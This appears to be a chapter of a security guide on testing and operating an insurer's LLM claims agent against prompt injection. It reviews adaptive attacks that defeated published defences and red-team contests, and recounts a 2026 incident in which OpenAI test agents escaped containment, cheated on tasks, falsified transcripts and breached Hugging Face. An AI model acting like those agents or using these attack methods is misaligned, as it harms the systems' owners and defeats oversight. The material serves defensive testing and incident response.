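| Report to staff | The summary says everything is in order | The summary may still say everything is in order |

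The new agent can still pay the wrong amount. If the reader reports €500 instead of €180, the customer receives €320 too much. If the sender were a verified garage listed as the payee in the customer record, the garage would keep the extra €320. But it could get the same result by printing €500 on the invoice, so hidden text gives it little advantage over ordinary invoice fraud. The insurer can check for both by comparing the invoice with the usual price of the repair.

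Tool restrictions cannot prevent a false summary from persuading an employee to approve a suspicious payment or reject an honest claim. The approval screen should therefore show the original invoice and the customer record, with a warning that the summary comes from untrusted documents. The software must keep this warning attached when it stores the summary, because another agent might otherwise treat the summary as trusted text and follow an instruction in it.

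Suppose six of the ten frauds that succeed each month send money to an account the insurer doesn't know, while the other four inflate the attacker's own claim. The payee check stops the six and saves €3,000 a month, but the other four still cost €2,000.

Human approval may not recover much of that. If the rules send 300 payments a month to employees, including all four frauds, the reviews cost €1,500 at €5 each. They pay for themselves only if employees catch at least three of the four. At the 13.6% rate from the Claude Code test, employees would prevent about €270 in losses. Narrower rules that sent only 60 payments for review would cost €300, and employees would need to catch 15% of the fraud to cover that. Claims staff who examine three payments a day should do better than programmers who answer dozens of prompts in one session, but the insurer should test this by adding fake frauds to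 the queue.

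## Testing whether the defences hold

The insurer's redesigned agent depends on claims that nobody has checked, such as the claim that hidden text in an invoice can't change who gets paid. A security test is a serious attempt to prove such a claim wrong. A failed attempt is some evidence for the claim but not proof, because a different attacker might succeed.

### A test plan for the claims agent

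1. **Fix the claim.** "The agent is secure" is too vague to test. The insurer can test two narrower claims: that no email or attachment can make the agent pay an account outside the customer record, and that fewer than 4% of hostile claims lead to an inflated payment.

2. **State what the attacker knows and can spend.** The testers should know the whole design, including the reader model's instructions, because former employees know it too. They should also have unlimited practice on their own copy of the model, since its weights are public. On a test copy of the full system, they get one submission per claim.

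3. **Choose attacks on the model and on the system around it.** Hidden text attacks the reader model. Sending two invoices at the same moment, to get past the rule about second payments on a claim, attacks the ordinary software.

4. **Define success in advance.** For the second claim, success could mean any payment above the genuine invoice, according to the payment service's records. If the insurer waits until it has seen the results, its staff may be tempted to dismiss an awkward one as unrealistic.

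5. **Measure normal performance too.** An agent that rejects every claim would resist every fraud. Attacks can also disrupt honest work without reaching their goal. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), an agent running on DeepSeek V3.1 completed 94.4% of its users' tasks normally and 79.5% under attack, although the attackers got what they wanted only 23.2% of the time.

6. **Set an acceptance threshold.** Suppose the insurer will tolerate losing €1,000 a month to inflated payments. With 50 attackers who could each take €500, it can accept a success rate of €1,000 / (50 × €500) = 4%. For payments to unknown accounts, the threshold is zero. Ordinary software is supposed to make these impossible, so a single success means there is a bug to fix.

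### How fixed attack sets mislead

Many evaluations run a published list of attacks against a model and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but developers can train on the listed attacks, and a real attacker who fails with one wording will try another. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence.

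A defence for an image classifier can stop a standard attack and still be vulnerable. Suppose the defence rounds every pixel value before the classifier sees it. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and an attack that relies on it fails, even though harmful changes still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding, then check the result on the real system. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published attacks on defences that obscured gradients, and said in their title that such defences give a false sense of security. The year before, Carlini and Wagner had bypassed ten methods of detecting altered images.

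Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that language-model researchers then neglected the lesson that defences should be tested with attacks adapted to them. They tested most new defences with either old attack strings or general-purpose search programs with small budgets.

Government testers had found the same weakness in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran with the UK AI Security Institute. The team attacked an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. They developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on others they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also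 worked in AgentDojo's travel, chat and banking environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the victim's system.

CAISI also warns against relying on one average. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five hostile tasks. Getting the agent to run a malicious program worked often and could do great damage, while large-scale file theft worked less often but would also be serious. The insurer should likewise report payments and leaked records separately.

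### Twelve defences and four ways of attacking them

Nasr and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Three add to or rearrange the prompt, three train the model on attacks, four filter text with a separate detector, and two rely on a check meant to be hidden from the attacker.

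Each attack repeatedly proposes a text, scores the result, and keeps and improves the best attempts. The gradient version calculates which words to swap. The reinforcement-learning version further trains an attacking model to write successful texts. The search version uses a language model to rewrite earlier attempts for up to 800 queries, and the fourth version uses people.

The table shows the search results for seven of the defences, all protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo.

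| Defence | Honest tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting (marks text by source) | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% |
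| MELON (secret second run) | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed barely half as many legitimate tasks with it. A perfect score on fixed attacks can mean little. Without any added defence, the fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

The other five defences did no better. Fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, but the team's attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The team's attacks also succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised prompt. They succeeded in every case tried against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist jailbreaks; StruQ, which separates instructions from data; and Data Sentinel, which has a detector model repeat a secret key.

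The test conditions favoured the attackers. For example, the search program had access to each filter's confidence score, which the insurer would never show a claimant. But keeping a defence's workings secret offered limited protection. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with it.

The team did not test designs such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the team's attacks would necessarily have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. The paper therefore shows that 12 attempts to make a model or filter recognise hostile text failed, but it offers much less evidence about defences that limit what an agent can do.

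In the human version, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded on each, while the program succeeded on 69%. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. Much of the human advantage therefore came from having many people with different ideas.

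### Results from 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger contest, in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models, mostly from 2025. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if it made the agent do something harmful and left no sign of it in the agent's reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

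About 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but contestants still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so the contestants showed no sign of running out of ideas. However, they could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, an advantage few real attackers have.

By autumn 2026, attacks saved from that contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether this meant that developers had solved the problem. The Google DeepMind team assigned 16 agents to each of 100 scenarios. The agents shared notes and their best attempts, and could query the target 320 times in total. The table shows the results when Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker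 in the study, ran the agents.

| Target model | Scenarios broken within 150 queries | Scenarios broken within 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

The strength of the attacker mattered as much as the number of queries. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attacking agents, Gemini 4 Argon resisted all 100 scenarios for 150 queries, so a developer who had tested only with that attacker would have reported a perfect score.

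The team switched off the filters that normally surround the Gemini models, so these percentages don't describe Google's products. It ran one smaller test with the filters on, using GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash. The agents succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries, compared with 2 of 80 for an existing open-source attack.

The attackers' goals were also harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's health readings during a tutoring task. A model might refuse an openly harmful action more often, but a harmless-looking goal is realistic for the insurer because a fraudulent payment looks much like an honest one. The insurer's agent also uses an open-weight model, and all three open-weight models in the study failed in 99 of 100 scenarios. The insurer should expect its reader model to fail too, and focus its testing on whether the payment rules still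 hold when it does.

### What repeated attempts do to the numbers

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 5% chance per attempt, 20 attempts give 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

A tester can use the same formula to work out how high the true success rate could be when no trial succeeds. If the rate were 1%, the chance of no success in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 failures, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, but can't rule out a rate just under that. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success.

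For the insurer's 4% threshold, 74 trials without a successful attack are enough. If one attack succeeds, the insurer needs 117 trials in total to reach the same confidence. Each trial should be a complete attack on a different claim, with all the practice and retries the test plan allows, because the threshold applies to attackers, not single messages.

However, attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the 5% is an average over 100 scenarios, and the attack always works in five of them and never works in the other 95. Twenty attempts on a randomly chosen scenario then succeed 5% of the time, the same as one attempt. CAISI repeated its five hostile tasks 25 times each, and average success rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded on every task. Some tasks were evidently much harder than others,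 and repetition helped less with those.

A test in which every attack fails is also weaker evidence when the attacks are not independent. If a tester makes 300 attack messages by rewording ten ideas 30 times each, and all versions of an idea tend to fail together, the test may provide little more evidence than ten independent trials. Ten failed attacks are consistent with a true attack success rate as high as 26%.

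Both calculations are too optimistic for the defender if the attacker adapts. An attacker who starts with a 5% chance of success and gains one percentage point after each failure has a 96% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts, compared with 64% if the chance stays at 5%. The upper limit calculated from a test with no successes no longer applies when the attacker switches to a method the test didn't include. For GPT-5 Mini, no successes in 80 scenarios would have suggested a true rate below about 4%, but the adaptive search reached 75%.

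### Benchmarks, tools, experts and contests

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with fixed attacks | Whether known attacks work, and how two versions compare | Anything new |
| Automated attack tool | How success grows with queries and with a stronger attacker | Ideas its search never reaches, and parts of the system it isn't connected to |
| Expert red team (specialists hired to attack the system) | How weaknesses in the model, tools and business rules combine | A precise success rate, because experts make few attempts |
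| Public contest | Whether anyone among hundreds of people can find a way in | How often real attacks would succeed |

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends contests particularly for models that already resist known attacks. Contests can also show how well attacks on one model work on others. Dziemian and colleagues tried successful attacks on other models, and those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the target. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. Using attacks that have already succeeded against a strong model therefore makes a test more informative.

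Success rates per attempt in a contest are harder to interpret because people differ in skill and put more effort into some challenges than others. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 28.8% of submissions beat Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and 43.7% beat it with Spotlighting, but this does not show that Spotlighting helped the attackers. In the larger contest, four of the five attack templates that worked most widely each had only one contributor.

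The insurer can't afford a contest with a $40,000 prize pool like the larger one's. It can run a benchmark after every change, run an automated tool against the reader model overnight, and hire experts to test the system before launch. Suppose the experts charge €15,000. A flaw that let all 50 attackers take €500 each would cost €25,000 a month, or €75,000 over three months, so hiring the experts is worthwhile if they have at least a 20% chance of finding such a flaw before criminals do.

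### When the judge makes mistakes

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of transcripts, so testers usually have a program decide which attacks succeeded. A rule that checks for a particular payment is reliable but narrow. A language model can judge more complicated outcomes but makes more errors. In *INFUSE* (2026), a model judge counted 19.6% of attack runs as successful and a rule-based check counted 15.4%.

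A judge's small errors matter most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose the true success rate is 1% and the judge correctly classifies 98% of successes and 98% of failures. In 1,000 trials, it would flag about 10 real successes and about 20 failures, so the tester would report a 3% success rate. Reading the 30 flagged transcripts would correct most of this error. The tester should also read a sample of the others, because a judge can miss a kind of success that nobody expected.

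An attacking program can also learn to exploit the judge that scores its attacks. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the program earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which did not show that the defence was weak. The team then manually checked every attack it reported. Tests of what models can do have a similar problem. CAISI read transcripts and found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a hacking exercise by looking up the answer online.

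A tester should therefore publish how often the judge agrees with people. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection had three people label each of 600 answers by how the model had responded to a request. Its judge matched the majority label 91.5% of the time. The three people agreed with each other only moderately until Reflection merged two similar categories, refusing and redirecting, so some of the apparent error came from unclear definitions. Dziemian and colleagues required a score above 7 out of 10 from their model judge. They say they chose this cut-off from experience with earlier contests, without tuning it on the new data. A different cut-off could have changed every model's success rate.

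### Who does the testing

Companies that sell filters benefit when their filters test well, and those that sell testing benefit from worry about attacks. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked specifications for top-level red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness among all priorities. Irregular, which sells red-teaming, helped design the interviews and workshop that produced the ranking.

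The conflicts can be less obvious. Gray Swan, which ran the larger contest, shares attacks on each developer's models with that developer. This helps developers improve their models, but a model trained on those attacks will do better when someone reuses them as a test. Gray Swan also supplied attack data for training Beam. If Gray Swan then tested Beam with similar attacks, the results could overstate how well Beam resists attack, even if everyone acted honestly.

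Five of the people who wrote *The Attacker Moves Second* also helped create CaMeL, one of the designs the study left out. Their technical reason for omitting it is sound, but readers comparing CaMeL with the 12 broken defences should know that it didn't face the same attacks.

In the 2026 study, Google DeepMind's own model was the most resistant, but Gemini had helped write the scenarios. The model still failed in a third of them, and that finding is more convincing than the ranking because it goes against the company's interest.

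Before buying a filter, the insurer should ask the seller what the attackers knew, how many attempts they had and how many honest messages the filter blocked. It should then pay someone else to attack the filter, for a fee that doesn't depend on the result, and let that person choose the attacks.

### Testing again after a change

A test result applies only to the version tested, so the insurer should test again when it changes the model, its instructions, a tool, a filter or a payment rule. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, lists "life cycle triggers" among its testing requirements, along with attacker knowledge and acceptance criteria.

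Small changes to a model may be harmless. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found no significant loss of safety in two compressed versions of the model, but testing only the full version could not have shown this. Training had larger effects. One stage made Beam's safety-trained version refuse or redirect 8.3% more harmful requests but answer 10.5% fewer harmless ones, and the next stage partly reversed both changes. Settings can also matter, as saved attacks from the larger contest worked 30% of the time on a version of Kimi K2 that reasons before answering and 35% of the time on one that doesn't.

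The insurer should keep every attack that has succeeded and rerun them all after each change. This is a good way to catch old weaknesses that have returned, but the set is fixed, so a major change also needs new adaptive attacks. Small differences between versions may be chance. If five of 100 attacks succeeded before a change and eight of 100 after it, the insurer can't tell whether the agent got worse. It should run several hundred more trials, or read the transcripts of the eight successful attacks to find out whether the change caused any of them to succeed.

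## Running the system and responding to incidents

To retest after every change, the insurer has to know when something has changed. Change control means recording, approving and testing every change before it reaches customers. For an ordinary program, that mostly means tracking the code, but the claims agent's behaviour also depends on its weights, instructions, filter settings and permissions, and on the records it looks up. A different department may control each of these.

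The insurer should therefore give the whole combination one release number. The release record lists the hash of the weights, the exact text of the instructions, the tool definitions, the payment rules, the filter's threshold and each component's permissions. If a claims manager adds a sentence to the instructions, that is a new release, even though the code is unchanged. Customer records change too often to include in the release record, so the insurer can instead log which ones the agent read for each claim.

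### When a supplier changes the model

The insurer runs its own copy of an open-weight model, which changes only when someone replaces the file. Suppose it also rents a model over the internet to read invoices in other languages. The supplier may replace that model without changing its name, because the new one is cheaper or corrects an error. The insurer's software would carry on as before, but with a different model from the one the insurer tested.

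The old model's pass in the 74-trial test for the 4% threshold provides no evidence about the new model, which might obey hidden text in 10% of attempts. Even an improved model can obey hidden text more often, since a model that follows instructions more faithfully may also follow hostile ones more faithfully.

The insurer should ask for a fixed, dated version where the supplier offers one, and its contract should require notice before the supplier changes or withdraws that version. It can also send the rented model the same test messages every night. The wording of the answers will vary, so the insurer should compare the share of invoices the model reads correctly and the share of attacks it obeys with previous nights' results. If a new model obeys 10% of attacks, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of 30 independent attacks will succeed. If either share changes suddenly, the insurer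 should run a full test with new attacks.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the new version first processes copies of real claims while the old version makes the decisions. It then takes over 10% of claims, and later all of them. This works well for finding faults that affect honest customers. If the new version rejects twice as many of their claims as the old one, 1,000 claims a month are enough to detect the difference.

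Trying the new version on 1,000 claims is a poor way to find security weaknesses, because only about five of those claims are hostile. If the new version doubled the attackers' success rate from 20% to 40%, the insurer would see two successful frauds on average instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. Attack tests therefore have to come before the release.

The insurer should also assign each customer to one version. If its software chose a version at random for every message, an attacker could resend an invoice until it reached the weaker one.

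Rollback means returning to an earlier release. The insurer has to keep the whole release, because combining old instructions with new weights creates an untested version. Rollback can't recall a payment or an email, and it leaves in place anything the faulty version wrote, such as summaries in customer files. It can also restore a permission that the insurer removed for a good reason, so someone should check permissions separately.

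### Retiring a model

When the insurer retires a model that it fine-tuned on customers' emails, it has to delete the weights from the main server, backups and test machines. If it encrypted every copy, destroying the keys makes even forgotten copies unreadable. It must then close the agent's accounts, cancel its credentials and remove any scheduled jobs that call it. Before deleting anything, someone should check whether an open dispute or investigation needs the records.

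### What to log

The log for a claim should let an investigator reconstruct what the agent read, what the model produced and what the software did next. It should record the release number, the documents, the model's outputs, every tool call with its values and the credential used, the result of each policy check, and the name of any employee who approved a payment. It should also include refused tool calls, because a run of refusals may be the first sign of an attack.

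The agent must not be able to edit these records. The payment service and the mail server keep their own logs, which are better evidence than the agent's account of what it did.

Complete logs create a privacy problem because claims emails contain medical details. MeriTalk reports that participants in a NIST workshop identified the same conflict between keeping prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. The insurer could encrypt the full text, restrict access to two named people, and delete the text after six months. It could keep hashes and tool calls for longer.

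Many organisations delete logs after 90 days, which might be too soon. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, lists three recent delays. Anthropic took 72 days to detect a false tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach.

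### Telling an attack from drift

Drift is a gradual change that makes a model's inputs differ from the data it learned from. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, lists drift among unintentional AI failures, and poisoning and backdoors among intentional ones. The two kinds of failure can look the same on a monitoring screen. If the classifier's average fraud score falls by a quarter in a month, honest claims may have changed, or fraudsters may have found a photo trick that fools it.

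The insurer should first rerun a stored set of old claims. If their scores have changed, something in the system has changed, and the release records should show whether anyone approved it. If the scores are the same, the incoming photos are different, and the insurer should check where they come from. A hailstorm affects hundreds of customers in one region, and weather records will confirm it. If the fall in scores comes from a dozen accounts using the same garage, an investigator should look into it.

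Another clue is who gains from the errors. Drift tends to produce mistakes in both directions, while fraud produces mistakes that favour the claimant. A patient attacker can spread changes over many accounts and months so that they look like drift. Staff shouldn't retrain the classifier on the new photos until they know the cause, because retraining could teach it to accept the fraud.

### Why four in five alarms are false

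Suppose the insurer adds a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of honest claims. If 50 of 10,000 claims are attacks, it raises 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 true alarms and 9,950 × 0.02 = 199 false ones. Only about 19% of the alarms are real, because honest claims outnumber attacks by 199 to one.

| Situation | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
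| The detector as described | 47.5 | 199 | 19% |
| It wrongly flags 0.5% of honest claims | 47.5 | 50 | 49% |
| A second check confirms 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones | 43 | 10 | 81% |
| Attackers send only five hostile claims a month | 4.75 | 200 | 2% |

The second check could be the comparison with a garage's records. It helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the detector. The last row shows that if good defences drive most attackers away, almost every remaining alarm is false, which gives staff more reason to ignore alarms.

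The insurer should therefore choose its response to an alarm according to how much that response disrupts its work. Holding one payment for a few hours causes so little disruption that the insurer can do it for all 247 alarms. Stopping the whole agent for half an hour each time would keep it idle for about 123 hours a month, or 17% of the time. The insurer should stop the agent only when a second check has confirmed the alarm, or when something happens that never should, such as a payment to an unknown account.

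### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the public model repository. OpenaI ran the agents with reduced safeguards because the test measured whether models could exploit software flaws, and the test environment had no direct internet access. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

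Containment failed because agents that were supposed to be separate shared a supporting service, through which they could indirectly reach each other and the outside world. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

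A faulty test contributed to this. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other. Agents that couldn't complete a task as intended looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour.

Detection failed several times, although people or tools had noticed something on each occasion.

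| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet | Agents were still exchanging messages in June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the message board | On-call staff decided the test could continue |
| 5 July | Responders found unusual activity while restoring the shared service, which had failed | They rebuilt it, and agents reached the internet again within two days |
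| 19 July | An alert reported unusual activity linked to internal accounts | Responders stopped the test and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

By then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion on its own. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face published a disclosure on 16 July and told the police, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. The companies discovered the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

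OpenAI has since cut outgoing network access from its research systems. It now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines with two separate layers of network isolation, and it has expanded automated monitoring of models' written reasoning and tool use. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default from June, when the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

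OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company tested the claim on an incident it had already studied. The June alert also reached people in time, so an earlier page would have helped only if they had acted on it.

METR's review can't settle such questions. The team had six days at OpenAI, focused on 7 to 13 July, and did not examine the company's own investigation or its planned repairs. The account of the missed warnings therefore depends on OpenAI, although OpenAI had little to gain by inventing them. METR also used AI models to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that these models were "very credulous" and often accepted the agents' reasoning.

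The two reports also differ on whether the records are reliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and the two statements may refer to different records.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and to be allowed to run the models involved. US Senator Edward Markey has proposed a five-member federal board to investigate major cyber and AI incidents.

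### What the American guidance asks for

NIST had already begun to revise its advice. On 14 May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants and later summarised it in Internal Report 8621. According to ExecutiveGov, participants warned that ordinary monitoring of networks and logins may not reveal a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. They also said that suppliers often hold the evidence an investigator needs, so contracts should guarantee access to it and prompt notice of incidents.

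NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, which it last revised in April 2025. One part would cover cyberattacks involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse and malfunction. MeriTalk notes that the plan sets no deadlines.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published more specific advice in the form of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The table draws on The National Law Review's summary.

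| Stage | What the agencies recommend | What the insurer can adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare (practices 1 and 2) | Restrict access, build ways to stop agents quickly, hold drills, and start only when senior leaders accept the risk | A tested off switch and a named person allowed to use it |
| Detect (3 and 4) | Monitor the model, its software, the computer and the network, and attack the monitors to test them | Alerts from the payment service and mail server |
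| Respond (5 and 6) | Preserve evidence, shut down affected agents, pause similar ones and revoke credentials | The same steps for every agent that shares data |
| Recover (7) | Rebuild from verified copies and check every control before restarting | A retest that includes the original attack |
| Report (8 to 10) | Tell affected parties and the government, and share lessons publicly | A contact list that it prepares in advance |

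The agencies also recommend canaries, which The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes as a way to detect agents that have gained access beyond their limits. A canary could be a fake customer record that no legitimate task needs, so any attempt to read it raises an alarm with almost no false positives.

The practices suit AI laboratories better than insurers. Their central definition covers agents that depart from their task without anyone telling them to, so it excludes prompt injection. The TechRadar contributor also objects that the monitoring list omits the logins and access tokens that a company's agents use to act. His firm sells incident-response services, but the objection is sound, because the insurer's agents could do nothing harmful without a credential.

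### An incident at the insurer

Suppose the insurer adds a second agent that writes to garages. It can look up customer records and email any address in a claim file. A later update accidentally removes the label that marks the reader model's summaries as untrusted. A fraudster hides instructions in an invoice, the reader model copies them into a summary, and the second agent follows them and starts emailing customer records to an outside address.

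At 14:00, the mail server's log shows 40 messages to an address that nobody at the insurer has emailed before. This is rare enough to trigger a page to the employee on call, who has written authority to stop any agent without asking a manager.

She first revokes the second agent's credentials and blocks new ones. She also has to find out whether the agent could read a signing key, the secret the system uses to issue credentials. At OpenAI, a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. If the insurer's key was exposed, revoking individual credentials would achieve little until the insurer replaced the key.

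She then contains the connected tools by switching off outgoing email and record lookups for both agents and holding all payments. Isolating the computer that runs the second agent might not have stopped the attack. Another copy of the agent could still read the hostile text in the customer file, and the tools run on other machines that would still accept a valid credential. Responders at OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts and disable 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages. They shut down most of the affected model family by 23 July but found another version still running six days later.

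Before anyone cleans up, the insurer preserves evidence by copying the invoice, the summary, the release record, the model's outputs and settings, and every tool call. Investigators will want to reproduce the incident but may not be able to. Microsoft explains that conventional software produces the same fault when given the same input, but a model may answer the same prompt differently later. Language models usually choose among likely tokens at random, and the customer file or a rented model may have changed in the meantime.

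One harmless replay is weak evidence that the agent ignores the hidden text. If the agent obeys it in 20% of runs, investigators need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this happen at least once. They should use fake tools in these runs so that no more records leak.

Staff may want a language model to help read the logs. Hugging Face tried commercial models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company then used an open-weight model on its own hardware to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company's systems. The agencies' practices recommend cross-checking with a model from a different family than the one involved, and having people verify the key facts. The insurer should choose and install that model before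 an incident.

To restore service, the insurer returns to the last release that had the label and removes every summary written since the faulty update, because deleting only the hostile one would leave any others the fraudster had planted. It then retests the system with the original invoice and new variants, and checks that the mail alarm now sounds after one message instead of 40. A senior manager signs the decision to restart. OpenAI's rebuild in early July shows the danger of skipping the retest, because the rebuilt service closed one way out but left agents another.

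The insurer can use the mail server's log to identify the customers whose records were sent out, and tell them what was taken without alarming other customers. The insurer also notifies the garage named on the invoice, its own suppliers if their products were involved, and the authorities, some of which may require a first notice before the investigation is finished.

### What counts as a flaw in a model

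Outsiders sometimes find a weakness before criminals do. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the responsible organisation privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, and publishes afterwards. OpenAI followed this process for the flaws its agents had found in Artifactory, the shared repository software, reporting them to the developer, JFrog, and helping to check the patches.

The public catalogue for such flaws is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which MITRE runs with US government funding. Each CVE record gives one flaw a number and names the affected product and versions, so that users can check whether their version has the flaw. One of the Artifactory flaws now has a CVE number. A model's tendency to attack shared services when a task is impossible is harder to record in this way, because no single line of code causes it and perhaps every version of the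 model has it.

| Finding | Who can fix it | Does a CVE record fit? |
|---|---|---|
| A library runs hidden code when it loads a model file | The library's developer | Yes |
| Hidden text makes a commercial assistant send out private files | The assistant's developer, by restricting what it may send | Usually |
| The insurer's own agent obeys a summary | The insurer | No, because nobody else uses that system |
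| An altered photo fools a classifier | Whoever trains it, and only in part | Rarely, because every classifier has such photos |
| A backdoor in published weights | The publisher, but it can't recall copies | Yes, if the record can name the affected files |

The second row has a precedent in CVE-2025-32711, which Microsoft published in June 2025 for a flaw that let attackers extract data through its 365 Copilot assistant by sending an email. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers. When a model's weights are open, the publisher can release a better version, but each operator has to install it and retest its own system.

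Severity scores fit machine-learning flaws less well than the records do. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates a flaw out of ten, based on factors such as the difficulty of the attack, the access it requires, and the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. It doesn't account for the share of attempts that succeed, so an injection that works 5% of the time could score the same as one that always works. Repeated attempts can make the first nearly as dangerous, and the harm also depends on what the system around the model can do. A useful report therefore includes the success rate, the number of attempts, the exact version and the tools the model had.

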